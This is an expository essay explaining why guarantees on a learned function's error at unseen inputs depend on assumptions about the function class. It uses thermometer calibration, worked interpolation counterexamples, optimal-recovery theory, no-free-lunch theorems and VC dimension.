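# Why out-of-sample guarantees for learned functions need restrictions on the function class

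## What does a guarantee about unseen inputs promise?

Scientists and engineers often estimate a function from examples. They record a system's outputs at a limited number of inputs, use a learning method to turn the records into a formula or a program, and then apply it to inputs that nobody recorded. An out-of-sample guarantee is a proven limit on the error at those inputs. Approximation theorists, machine-learning theorists and control engineers have all derived such limits, and every one relies on some assumption beyond the recorded examples. Which assumption is sufficient depends on exactly what the guarantee limits.

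### A thermometer calibrated at four temperatures

Precision thermometry is an example. The International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90) defines temperatures from about −259 °C to 962 °C through the electrical resistance of platinum wire. A laboratory cannot measure a wire at every temperature, so it relies on fixed points, temperatures at which a pure substance changes phase. It needs four for the range from 0 °C to 660 °C: the triple point of water (0.01 °C, where ice, liquid and vapour coexist) and the freezing points of tin, zinc and aluminium. The *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90* (2018), published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, describes the rest of the procedure. The laboratory divides each measured resistance by the resistance at the water point, compares the ratio with a reference curve common to all such thermometers, and fits the small differences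 with a cubic polynomial. The cubic has three free coefficients and there are three metal points, so the fitted curve passes through every calibration point exactly.

The ground truth f is the fixed, unknown function that produced the data. Here, f takes a resistance ratio of one particular wire and returns the temperature at which the wire has that ratio. The data are the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) of ratios and temperatures. The learned function f̂ is the calibration curve that the laboratory computes from these pairs. Every ratio other than the four in the data is out of sample.

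The recorded outputs are slightly wrong, so yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the noise. According to BIPM, impurities usually dominate the uncertainty at the fixed points. Slightly impure tin, for example, freezes at a temperature a little off the official value, and repeating the measurement with the same tin does not average that error away. A cautious way to describe such errors is bounded noise, which assumes that |δᵢ| never exceeds a known number δ̄ but assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed within that bound. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues, 2021) uses this assumption and points out that it covers even a constant bias. The paper adds that δ̄ needs care in practice, since a new measurement can show that an old estimate of it was too small.

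Statisticians more often assume independent sampling, where the observed inputs are independent random draws from one distribution and the inputs later used to judge the learned function come from the same distribution. The thermometry laboratory doesn't draw its temperatures at random; it chooses to measure at the freezing point of zinc. Independence also fails in a physical plant whose state at one moment depends on its state the moment before, which is why Scharnhorst and colleagues don't assume it.

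The curve is right up to noise at the four calibration points. Between them it is off by an amount that nobody knows for a given wire, because a cubic cannot capture the effects of crystal orientation, grain size and impurities in the platinum. BIPM puts this uncertainty at up to 0.5 millikelvin (thousandths of a degree) or more. Its approximate formulas for the disagreement between individual thermometers give zero at the fixed points, about 0.2 millikelvin midway between water and tin, and about 0.4 midway between zinc and aluminium. Veltcheva, Garcia Izquierdo and colleagues (2023), in *Investigations of Type 3 non-uniqueness in standard platinum resistance thermometers*, compared sets of six to eight thermometers directly. In the British and Spanish sets, the thermometers mostly stayed within 0.1 to 0.2 millikelvin of the set's mean. These figures are upper limits, since they include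 the error of the comparison. The results are good evidence about platinum thermometers in general, but a guarantee for the next one off the production line also requires an assumption about what platinum wires can do.

### At every input, or on average

A pointwise guarantee bounds the error at a stated input, or at every input: |f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ ε(x). An average guarantee bounds the mean of |f(x) − f̂(x)|, or of some other loss, when x is drawn from a stated distribution. A pointwise bound that holds everywhere implies an average bound for any distribution. An average bound does not imply a pointwise one, and the error at some inputs can be much larger than the average.

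In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a neural network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as large. Given that average, errors of 0.1 or more can affect at most 2.8% of the inputs. The average doesn't show where those inputs lie, however, and the 2.8% limit is no longer guaranteed when inputs come from a different distribution.

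A bound on how often errors occur is enough for many purposes. The operator of a postal sorting machine that misreads one address in a thousand cares about the rate, not which addresses fail. A controller that must keep a reactor below a critical temperature needs a stronger guarantee, because a single excursion is a failure however rare it was under some distribution, and the controller's own actions help determine which states the reactor visits. Berner and colleagues list the numerical solution of differential equations and face recognition for access control among the uses that need accuracy at every input, along with any use where the distribution shifts after training. Scharnhorst and colleagues let the user choose between probabilistic and deterministic certification, which seems right because the choice depends on how serious a failure would be.

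### What one assumes and what one searches

Almost every treatment of learning uses two sets of functions that are easy to confuse. The function class, written 𝓕, is the set of functions assumed to contain the ground truth, and that assumption can be false. The hypothesis class is the set of functions from which the learner picks its answer. Choosing it is a design decision, like choosing a cubic for the thermometer, and the choice can be convenient or clumsy, but it isn't a claim about the world.

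The terminology is confusingly inconsistent. Binev, Bonito and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Learning*, call the function class a model class, Berner and colleagues call it a target class, and Scharnhorst and colleagues at one point write "hypothesis space" for the space they assume contains the ground truth. Binev and colleagues strictly distinguish the function class, which is whatever analysis of the application has established about f, from the set they search, which has a finite number of parameters and is chosen to approximate every member of the function class closely. They say that physics or a theorem usually supplies the function class for the solution of a differential equation, but that the right class for classifying images or video is "less transparent and open for debate".

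Restricting the hypothesis class alone does not bound the error at an unseen input. The error is the distance between f̂(x) and f(x), and the restriction limits only f̂(x). Even a learner that may return only constant functions can have an arbitrarily large error if nothing limits how much f varies. Thermometry provides a milder example. For temperatures up to the zinc point, the international scale allows either a quadratic through the water, tin and zinc points or a cubic that also passes through the aluminium point. For the same thermometer, the two curves agree at the three shared points and differ between them. BIPM cites a study of 50 thermometers in which the difference near 93 °C had a standard deviation of 0.48 millikelvin. Some of that probably comes from errors in the fixed-point measurements, as Veltcheva and colleagues note. Still, at most one of the two curves can be correct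 at 93 °C, even though both come from small, well-behaved hypothesis classes.

Engineers face the same difficulty when they model machines. *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems* (Milanese and Novara, 2004) observes that most methods fit a model from a class with finitely many parameters, and that choosing this class properly is a key problem. Theorists sometimes remove the problem by assuming that the ground truth f lies in the hypothesis class, which is called the realizable case. The class is then both the set the learner chooses from and an assumption about f, and the guarantee comes from the assumption.

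Guarantees also differ in what they bound. A guarantee can bound the ground truth f(x), for instance by placing the true temperature between 92.9 and 93.1 °C, or it can bound the gap |f(x) − f̂(x)|. Once f̂ is known, these two are interchangeable, because a gap of at most ε puts f(x) between f̂(x) − ε and f̂(x) + ε, and a range for f(x) gives a largest possible distance from f̂(x). A guarantee can also bound the behaviour of the learned function, for instance by establishing that the calibration curve always rises and never jumps. The laboratory can establish this by calculation from the formula it already has, without assuming anything about platinum. For the same reason, this bound implies nothing about the true temperature, and a smooth, steadily rising curve can still be wrong by a degree.

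### The range of the consistent functions

Given a function class 𝓕 and a noise bound δ̄, a function g in 𝓕 is consistent if it agrees with all the data up to the allowed noise, so that |g(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ δ̄ for every i. If the ground truth is in 𝓕 and the noise stays within δ̄, the ground truth is one of the consistent functions, but the data do not determine which one.

For an unseen input x, let high(x) be the largest value that any consistent function takes there and low(x) the smallest (strictly, the supremum and the infimum). Then low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ high(x), because f is itself consistent. No method can guarantee tighter bounds from the same information. If someone claims an upper bound b below high(x), some consistent function g has g(x) > b. The same data could have come in if g were the ground truth, and the claim would then be false. The same argument applies to the lower bound. Scharnhorst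 and colleagues compute these two values for the classes they study.

A workshop sensor makes the arithmetic easy. Let f now be the correction that one must add to the sensor's reading. A technician finds a correction of 0.0 °C at a reading of 0 °C and of 1.0 °C at a reading of 100 °C, each accurate to within 0.1 °C, and draws a straight line through the two. The line gives a correction of 0.5 °C at a reading of 50 °C and of 2.0 °C at 200 °C. How wrong these values can be depends on the function class:

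| Function class | Possible correction at 50 °C | Possible correction at 200 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.4 to 0.6 °C | 1.7 to 2.3 °C |
| Continuous functions that stay within 0.2 °C of some straight line | 0.0 to 1.0 °C | 0.9 to 3.1 °C |
| All continuous functions | no limit | no limit |

For straight lines, the value at 50 is the mean of the values at 0 and 100, so it has the same tolerance of 0.1. The value at 200 is twice the value at 100 minus the value at 0, which can reach 2 × 1.1 + 0.1 = 2.3. In the second row, the underlying line may miss each measurement by up to 0.3 (0.1 for noise and 0.2 for the departure from straightness), so its value at 50 is between 0.2 and 0.8. The true correction may differ from the line by another 0.2. Classes of this type, which contain all functions within a set distance of a simple family, are standard in *S-Procedure Relaxation* (Foucart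 and Liao, 2023). In the last row, a continuous function can pass through both measurements and take any value elsewhere.

All three rows have the same data, hypothesis class and learned line, and differ only in the assumption about the sensor. At 50 °C, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 °C in the first row and 0.5 °C in the second, but the third row has no guarantee.

The best single guess at an input x is the midpoint between low(x) and high(x), and its worst-case error is half the distance between them. The same idea applies to the whole function. Binev and colleagues look for the smallest ball, in a chosen measure of distance, that contains all the consistent functions. The ball's centre is the best possible answer, and its radius, the Chebyshev radius, is the smallest worst-case error that any method can reach. Placing a depot so that the farthest customer is as near as possible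 is the same geometric problem, and *On a Gradient Approach to Chebyshev Center Problems* (2026) lists facility location among its applications.

Finding the centre is often hard. It is easier to find some function that is consistent with the data. Any such function lies inside the ball, so its error cannot exceed the diameter, which is twice the worst-case error of the centre.

Engineers can also use the set of consistent functions without picking one. If every consistent model of a machine is stable, then the real machine is stable, even though nobody has identified it. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes a family of methods based on this reasoning. The set can also be empty. If a third measurement gave 0.9 °C at a reading of 50 °C, again within 0.1, no straight line would fit, and the technician would have to drop the assumption that the function is a straight line.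 The looser class in the second row would still fit the data, but this would not confirm it, because a check against data can only invalidate a prior assumption, as *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) notes.

### Three fields

Approximation theorists developed the worst-case view under the name "optimal recovery". *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) traces its notion of worst-case error to 1977 work by Micchelli and Rivlin, and Foucart and Liao see Kolmogorov's earlier influence. They describe the field as "a nonstatistical learning theory". It does not assume independent sampling, so it has no average case to assess, and it uses a function class in place of the distribution.

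Statistical learning theory instead developed mainly guarantees about average error, assuming that examples are sampled independently. The field's standard term for the learner's output is "hypothesis", as in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014).

Control engineers needed limits that hold for the particular machine they were working on, and they arrived at much the same sets as the approximation theorists. They call the approach set membership, and *Control-Oriented System Identification* cites Fogel's 1979 work for it. Milanese and Novara applied it to nonlinear systems, giving an optimal interval for the unknown function's value at any chosen input. They tried it on a water heater, a mechanical system with input saturation and a vehicle with controlled suspension.

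## Why can finite data alone not bound a function at an unseen input?

The workshop sensor lost its guarantee once its correction could be any continuous function, and taking more than two measurements would not have helped. Scharnhorst and colleagues state the general fact in a short remark. For any finite set of samples, any input x not among them, any proposed upper bound b on f(x) and any margin ρ > 0, some function in the space they study agrees with every sample and has a value above b + ρ at x. They explain that the space contains functions passing through any finite set of points. Three of the four researchers had already written in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones, 2020) that a guarantee is "clearly impossible" without assumptions on f. Neither paper gives a proof, but one takes only a few lines.

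### The proof

Suppose first that the recorded outputs are exact, so yᵢ = f(xᵢ). The proof uses any function g that matches these outputs, such as the ground truth itself, and a function u that equals 0 at every sampled input and 1 at the unseen input x.

1. For any number c, form the function g + c·u.
2. At a sampled input xᵢ its value is g(xᵢ) + c·0 = yᵢ, so it agrees with all the data.
3. At x its value is g(x) + c.
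4. Given b and ρ, choose c larger than b + ρ − g(x). The value at x is then above b + ρ.

A large negative c violates any proposed lower bound in the same way. Each of these functions would have produced the same records, so no analysis of the records can determine which one is the true function.

A suitable u always exists. For inputs on a line, the polynomial w(t) = (t − x₁)(t − x₂)…(t − xₙ) is zero at every sampled input but not at x, because x differs from each of them, so u(t) = w(t)/w(x) has the required values. For inputs with several coordinates, the squared distance from t to xᵢ can replace each factor (t − xᵢ). The argument can fail only in assuming that g + c·u still belongs to the function class, and every restriction that yields a guarantee makes that assumption false.

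A different learning method would not help, because the proof does not use f̂. Choosing each new input based on the earlier outputs would not help either. Suppose every output is zero and the experimenter's plan stops after inputs x₁, …, xₙ. If the ground truth had been c·u, with u built for exactly those inputs, the experimenter would have chosen the same inputs and recorded the same zeros. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) uses this technique to compare adaptive and fixed sampling plans. Its fixed plan always takes the measurements that the adaptive plan would take on the zero function.

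### Five zeros and a value of 1,000

Let the sampled inputs be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and let every recorded output be zero. The unseen input is 0.6. The product of the differences there is

w(0.6) = 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.1 × (−0.15) × (−0.4) = 0.00126.

The function c·w agrees with all five records for every c. Setting c = 1,000/0.00126, or about 794,000, gives it the value 1,000 at 0.6. This function is an ordinary polynomial of degree five that swings widely between the samples, to about 2,815 near 0.09 and about −2,815 near 0.91.

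A sixth sample, with a value of zero at 0.65, would rule this polynomial out. The new factor in the product would equal −0.05 at 0.6, so a polynomial with c set to about −15.9 million would fit all six samples and still equal 1,000 at 0.6. Each extra sample changes the c required, but nothing in the problem limits its size.

Finite data alone also cannot bound the integral of f, as Traub and Woźniakowski show in *Information and Computation*. They add c times the product of the squared differences to f, which leaves the samples unchanged and moves the integral by any desired amount. Without the squares, the integral might not change. The w in the example integrates to zero from 0 to 1 because it takes values of equal size and opposite sign at equal distances on either side of 0.5. With the squares, a c of about 284,000 moves the integral by 1. Traub and Woźniakowski conclude that one must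 restrict the class of integrands, and they go on to assume a limit on the first derivative.

Most people who saw five zeros in a row would guess that f(0.6) is also close to zero. That may be a good guess, but the polynomial shows that the data don't guarantee it. Someone who rejects the polynomial because real systems don't swing like that is restricting the function class, perhaps reasonably. But such a restriction can be wrong. For example, a lightly damped machine may run quietly at two test speeds and shake violently at a resonance between them.

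This problem affects robots that learn by trial. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) study controllers that must respect a safety limit in every trial while they are still learning how the machine responds. They note that nobody can certify a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, as safe without structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics. Their method therefore starts from a rough model of the machine and a known bound on the model's error. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe for every machine within that bound.

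### Continuous, smooth or Lipschitz

Adding the mildest assumption, continuity, does not rule out the polynomial, because the polynomial is already continuous. Bonito, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampling and reconstruction of convex functions* that a function that is merely continuous "can be anything away from the data sites".

Requiring f to be infinitely differentiable, so that it has no corners or breaks in any derivative, doesn't help either. Polynomials have this property too. A bump function makes the failure easier to picture. Put s = (t − 0.6)/0.1 and define

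β(t) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − s²)) when |s| < 1, and β(t) = 0 otherwise.

This function equals 1 at 0.6 and 0 outside the interval from 0.5 to 0.7, and it has derivatives of every order everywhere. The function 1,000·β therefore agrees with the five zeros and equals 1,000 at 0.6. Unlike the polynomial, it is 0 everywhere outside the interval, so a million more zeros sampled there would not rule it out. If samples fall closer to 0.6, a narrower bump fits between them.

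A bump must rise steeply, so a limit on steepness might exclude it. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to distance between inputs, and the function is Lipschitz if L is finite. A tent that rises in a straight line from 0 at 0.5 to 1,000 at 0.6 and falls back to 0 at 0.7 has L = 1,000/0.1 = 10,000. A tent of height one million on the same base has L = 10 million. Both tents are Lipschitz, so excluding them requires a bound on the constant, such as L ≤ 50, and not just the assumption that f is Lipschitz. Scharnhorst and colleagues call that assumption vacuous without a bound on the constant. They make the same point about their own setting, a reproducing-kernel Hilbert space, where the guarantee requires a limit on the function's size in that space as well as membership.

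### How large can a function be where nobody looked?

The functions in these examples all vanish on the data and are large at x. Researchers in optimal recovery used such functions to measure exactly what a function class can guarantee. Let M(x) be the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of |h(x)| among members h of the class that are zero at every sampled input. Suppose the class is symmetric (it contains −f whenever it contains f) and convex (it contains every weighted average of any two members). Then M(x) is the smallest worst-case error at x that any method can achieve with exact data. Osipenko, in *Optimal recovery of linear functionals and operators*, credits this theorem to Smolyak.

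Half of the proof shows that no method does better. If a member h of the class is zero at every data point, then by symmetry −h is also a member, and both functions give the same data. The method therefore returns the same estimate a at x for both. Its errors are |h(x) − a| and |h(x) + a|, which add up to at least 2|h(x)|, so at least one of them is |h(x)| or more.

The other half shows that some method has an error of at most M(x). Suppose two members of the class, f and g, take the same values at every sampled input. Then (f − g)/2 is zero at those inputs, and it belongs to the class because it is the average of f and −g. Its size at x is therefore at most M(x), so f(x) and g(x) differ by at most 2M(x). The midpoint of the possible values at x is therefore off by at most M(x).

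Under the same two conditions, a weighted sum of the observed outputs can achieve this error, a result that *Optimal Prediction of Multivalued Functions from Point Samples* (2024) describes as standard. M(x) is the error for the least favourable records, and a record of zeros is always one of them. Other records can leave a narrower range.

Traub and Woźniakowski (1977), in *General Theory of Optimal Error Algorithms and Analytic Complexity*, develop the criterion for a much wider set of problems, including integrals and differential equations, and generalise a lower bound that Micchelli and Rivlin had proved for linear problems. One of their examples is close to the case of the five zeros. If the fifth derivative of f is at most 120 in absolute value, then c is at most 1 in absolute value, because the fifth derivative of c·w is 120c. The polynomial that had reached 1,000 at 0.6 can now reach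 only 0.00126. No other function in the class that is zero on the data is larger at that point, so M(0.6) = 0.00126. The largest M(x) between 0 and 1 is about 0.0035. The best placement of five samples, which is not equally spaced, lowers this maximum to about 0.0020, by Traub and Woźniakowski's formula 2/4ⁿ.

The criterion also shows that some restrictions that look strong guarantee nothing. Suppose the second derivative of f is at most 1 in size and the only sample is f(0) = 0. Every straight line f(t) = ct passes through the sample and has a second derivative of zero, so f(1) can be anything. A second sample at a different input rules out all but one line and makes M(x) finite. Traub and Woźniakowski prove more generally that there is no bound at x if some function is zero at every sampled input, is nonzero at x, and has a value of zero for the quantity that the restriction limits. Polynomials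 of degree below k have a k-th derivative of zero, so a limit on the k-th derivative cannot give a bound without at least k samples.

### Fixed or unlimited

Many familiar classes are linear spaces, meaning that sums and multiples of members are also members. Examples include the continuous functions, the infinitely differentiable functions, the functions with any Lipschitz constant, and the polynomials up to a given degree.

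In a linear space with exact data, the data either determine f(x) completely or leave it unrestricted. Any two functions consistent with the data differ by a member of the space that is zero on the data. If every such member is also zero at x, all consistent functions agree there. Otherwise, some member h is zero on the data and nonzero at x, and adding a multiple c·h to a consistent function can produce any value at x without changing its fit to the data. Traub and Woźniakowski state as a lemma that, without a restriction beyond the linear space itself, the uncertainty is either zero or infinite.

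For polynomials, raising the allowed degree by one can remove the guarantee entirely. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most four has at most four zeros, so if f is known to be such a polynomial, the five recorded zeros force it to be zero everywhere, including at 0.6. If its degree may be five, f can be any constant multiple of w, so f(0.6) can be any number. A sixth sample at a new input would then determine f exactly.

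With exact data, a linear space alone gives an error bar that is either zero or infinite, and neither is useful. The usual remedy is to add a numerical limit, such as a Lipschitz constant of at most 50. The functions that meet this limit do not form a linear space, since doubling one can raise its constant to 100. M(x) stays finite because these functions cannot be scaled up freely.

Noise softens one of the two outcomes. Where f(x) was unlimited it stays unlimited, because allowing for noise only adds to the consistent functions. Where exact data fixed f(x), bounded noise leaves a finite range. Every polynomial of degree at most four satisfies

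f(0.6) = 0.0224·f(0) − 0.1536·f(0.25) + 0.8064·f(0.5) + 0.3584·f(0.75) − 0.0336·f(1).

If each output can be wrong by 0.1, the error at 0.6 can reach 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 0.137. At an input of 2, well outside the sampled range, the weights are 35, −160, 280, −224 and 70, and the same noise can cause an error of up to 76.9. Knowing the degree still bounds the error at 2, but the bound is too loose to be much use.

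### Where the argument stops

A restriction can bound a function at an unseen input without setting a numerical limit on its size or slope. Convexity is one example. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Suppose that f is convex and has the five recorded zeros. The line between the samples at 0.5 and 0.75 gives f(0.6) ≤ 0, and the line through the samples at 0.25 and 0.5, extended to the right, gives f(0.6) ≥ 0, so f(0.6) must be zero. If the outputs are instead 1, 0 and 1 at 0, 0.5 and 1, convexity limits f(0.25) to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. The proof fails here because the convex functions are not a linear space, and adding a large multiple of w to f makes it non-convex.

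Bonito and colleagues note that even for convex functions with values between −1 and 1, the worst-case error over the whole domain doesn't shrink to zero, however many samples one takes. In one dimension, suppose that the sample at 0, the left edge of the domain, gives 1 and all the others give −1. The function may fall to −1 almost immediately after 0, or it may descend in a straight line to the next sample, so just to the right of 0 nearly every value from −1 to 1 remains possible. This problem occurs only near the edges. At any fixed input inside the domain, the range of possible values shrinks as samples accumulate around it.

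A known range limits f(x) even without data. For example, a probability must lie between 0 and 1. But if f can be any continuous function within that range, samples cannot narrow the limit at an unseen input x. Let g be a continuous function that fits the data and stays within the range, let v be any value in the range, and let β be a continuous function with values between 0 and 1 that equals 1 at x and 0 at every sampled input. Then (1 − β)·g + β·v also fits the data and stays within the range, but equals v at x.

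If there are only finitely many possible inputs, one can in principle observe them all. A sensor with an 8-bit output has 256 possible readings, and a technician who measures the correction at each one has what Traub and Woźniakowski call complete information, so there is no unseen input to bound. If the technician measures only 255 of them, the last correction could still be any value, since a function that is 1 at the remaining reading and 0 elsewhere can serve as u. Measuring every input soon becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows. For example, a device with 64 on/off switches has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ settings.

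Infinitely many samples can determine f(x) if f is continuous and the sampled inputs come arbitrarily close to x, because the outputs converge to f(x) as the inputs approach x. But after any finite number of samples, a gap remains around x, and f could have a bump of any height there. The estimate therefore converges, but its error cannot be bounded at any finite stage. If the samples do not come arbitrarily close to x, even infinitely many may not be enough. For any number c, the function c·sin(πt) is zero at every whole number and equals c at t = 0.5, so zeros at all the whole numbers do not bound f(0.5).

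## Does it help to ask only for a low average error?

A narrow bump breaks a guarantee about the input where it occurs, but it barely changes how often predictions fail. A guarantee about the average error might therefore be possible even when a pointwise guarantee is not, provided that the error at any single input is bounded. Without that bound, a tall enough bump can change the average, just as it changed the integral. Statistical learning theorists usually ensure the error is bounded by studying binary classification, where every output is 0 or 1. They judge a learned function by its error rate, the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

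Guaranteeing a low average error before the data arrive still requires a restricted function class. Once a function has been learned, its error rate can be measured on fresh cases without any such restriction, but the result applies only to inputs like the ones in the test.

### No method succeeds on every task

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a "no-free-lunch" theorem for guarantees made in advance. For any learning method and any number m of training examples below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution of inputs and a noiseless ground truth f for which, with probability at least 1/7, the method has an error rate of at least 1/8. For the device with 64 on/off switches, the theorem applies to every training set of fewer than about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ examples.

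The proof finds the bad task by averaging over many candidates:

1. Pick 2m inputs and make them equally likely. There are 2²ᵐ ways to label them with 0s and 1s, and each labelling is a possible ground truth.
2. Fix the m training inputs and take any input v that is not among them. Sort the labellings into pairs that differ only at v. Both members of a pair produce the same training data, so the method predicts the same label at v for both, and it is wrong for exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the method is wrong at v half the time.
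3. The training examples cover at most m of the 2m inputs, so at least half of the inputs are unseen. The error rate averaged over labellings is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼.
4. At least one labelling must do as badly as the average. Under that labelling, the expected error rate is at least ¼.
5. Let p be the probability that the error rate exceeds 1/8. Since the rate never exceeds 1, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This must be at least ¼, so p is at least 1/7.

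The pairs in step 2 serve the same purpose as g and g + c·u in the interpolation argument. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026) gives the whole proof in a form that a computer can check.

The fractions 1/8 and 1/7 come from choosing a domain just large enough for the argument. An exercise in the same textbook gives a stronger bound for larger domains. If there are at least k·m possible inputs, some task has an expected error rate of at least ½ − 1/(2k). With a hundred times as many possible inputs as examples, the bound is 0.495, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

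The bad task depends on the method and on m. *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) points out that there need not be a single task on which the method keeps failing as m grows. Another method, such as one that ignores the data and always returns f, does perfectly on the bad task. The theorem rules out a method with a guarantee for every task, but it does not determine how well any method does on the tasks people actually have.

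### Are all methods equally good?

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s concerns the average error over all possible tasks, rather than the error on the worst one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds. The remaining two could be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts for them, one labelling makes both predictions right, one makes both wrong, and two make only one right. Averaged over the four labellings, every method therefore has an error of ½ on the unseen bowls.

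The result holds even for perverse methods. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between models, sets aside part of the data and picks the model that predicts that part best. Anti-cross-validation picks the model that predicts it worst, yet it does just as well on Wolpert's average. Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average.

The usual objection is that this average gives every function the same weight. If all labellings are equally likely, the labels are independent coin flips, and the six bowls already tasted carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that weighting all functions equally in effect means assuming that learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for a thousand years. Under equal weights, it is just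 as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. Sutherland adds that experience shows that some hypothesis classes work better than others, so the methods are not equivalent in the real world.

The objection that real tasks are not coin flips is a good reply to the claim that cross-validation is no better than its opposite. It doesn't weaken the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, because their proof uses random labels only to show that a bad task exists, not that such tasks are common. The objection also doesn't supply a guarantee, which would require saying what real tasks are like. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which performance on unseen inputs depends on how well the method is aligned with the distribution of ground truths that remain likely given the training set.

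A preference for simple functions is the most popular way to fill the gap, but it requires deciding which functions are simple. The textbook section *Limitations* gives an example with three yes/no variables x, y and z. Define a to be 1 when an odd number of them are 1, b to be 1 when x and y differ, and c to be 1 when y and z differ. These new variables describe the same eight situations. Expressing a in terms of x, y and z takes a large decision tree, but in the new description it is a single variable. Similarly, y is a single variable in the original description, but in the new one it is 1 exactly when an odd number of a, b and c are 1. A preference for simplicity is therefore partly a preference for certain variables, and whether those variables suit the task depends on facts about the world.

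Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the apparent conflict between Wolpert's theorem and learning theory by distinguishing two kinds of method. Wolpert's result concerns methods whose only input is data. Many standard methods also require the user to choose a model, meaning a set of candidate functions, and provably do nearly as well as that model allows. Cross-validation, unlike anti-cross-validation, has a justification of this kind.

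### VC dimension

Some classes of functions do allow a guarantee in advance. Suppose every fuse in a batch blows above the same unknown current. An engineer picks currents at random from some distribution, tries each on a new fuse, and then chooses any threshold that fits the results. After 369 trials, the chosen threshold has an error rate of at most 1% with probability at least 95%, even if the engineer knows nothing about the distribution. To see why, picture a strip of currents just below the true threshold that contains 1% of the probability, and a similar strip just above it. If at least one trial falls in each strip, every threshold that fits the results lies within the strips and misclassifies at most 1% of currents. The chance that all 369 trials miss a given strip is 0.99³⁶⁹, or about 2.5%, so the chance that they miss at least one of the two is at most 5%.

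A class is called PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if the same kind of guarantee is possible for any error rate ε > 0 and any failure probability δ > 0. For each choice of ε and δ, a single number of samples must be enough for every distribution of inputs and every ground truth in the class. The class of thresholds is PAC learnable even though it is infinite. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that the class of all functions on an infinite domain is not PAC learnable.

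The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, separates the two cases. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members produce every possible labelling of that set. Thresholds of the fuse type shatter any single current, since a fuse may blow there or not. They shatter no pair, because no threshold lets a fuse blow at the lower current and survive the higher one. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work out several cases:

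| Class of functions (output 1 on the set described) | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Half-lines with a fixed direction | 1 |
| Intervals on a line | 2 |
| Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes | 4 |
| Points where sin(θx) is positive, for any frequency θ | infinite |

The last class has only one adjustable number, so counting parameters can be a poor guide to how much a class can fit.

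A finite VC dimension is necessary because the no-free-lunch proof needs only a shattered set of 2m inputs. If the class shatters such a set, all the labellings in step 1 come from members of the class, so the guarantee has to cover the bad task. A class with infinite dimension shatters sets of every size, so no number of samples is enough. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) likewise conclude that no nontrivial guarantee exists for such a class without assumptions on the distribution.

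A finite dimension is sufficient because it sharply limits the possible labellings. By Sauer's lemma, a class of dimension d can label n inputs in at most about nᵈ ways, whereas unrestricted functions can label them in 2ⁿ ways. Intervals, for example, can label 100 points on a line in only 5,051 of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways. A function with an error rate above ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks exponentially with n, while the number of labellings grows only polynomially, so for large enough n, probably no such function in the class fits all the data. The full proof uses a second, imaginary sample to justify counting labellings of finitely many inputs instead of infinitely many functions. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to d/ε.

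This equivalence, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, is specific to classification with two labels. They note that a similar result holds for predicting numbers under the absolute or squared loss, but not for every learning task.

A low VC dimension does not make a class likely to contain the ground truth. Sutherland observes that one can take any class, choose an arbitrary function h, and flip every member's labels on the inputs where h equals 1. The VC dimension stays the same, though the new class may consist entirely of strange functions. The dimension measures how varied a class's members are, and it is no reason to prefer one class to another of the same dimension.

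If the ground truth may lie outside the class, the guarantee is only that, with enough samples, the learned function probably has an error rate at most ε above that of the best member of the class. If the best threshold for the fuses is wrong on 30% of currents, because the batch was a mixture of two types, the guarantee with ε = 1% allows an error rate of 31%. The set that the method searches is then only a hypothesis class, and restricting it does not limit the distance to the truth, as with the thermometer's cubic. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the error into the approximation error, which is the error of the best member and does not shrink with more data, and the estimation error, which is the rest. The VC dimension controls only the estimation error.

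### Success in the long run

Some learning methods have an expected error rate that converges to the lowest possible one under every distribution as the number of examples grows. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) credits Charles Stone with proving in 1977 that such methods, called universally consistent, exist. Suitable versions of the nearest-neighbour method are universally consistent. They label a new input by a majority vote among the k closest training inputs, where k grows with the number of examples, but more slowly.

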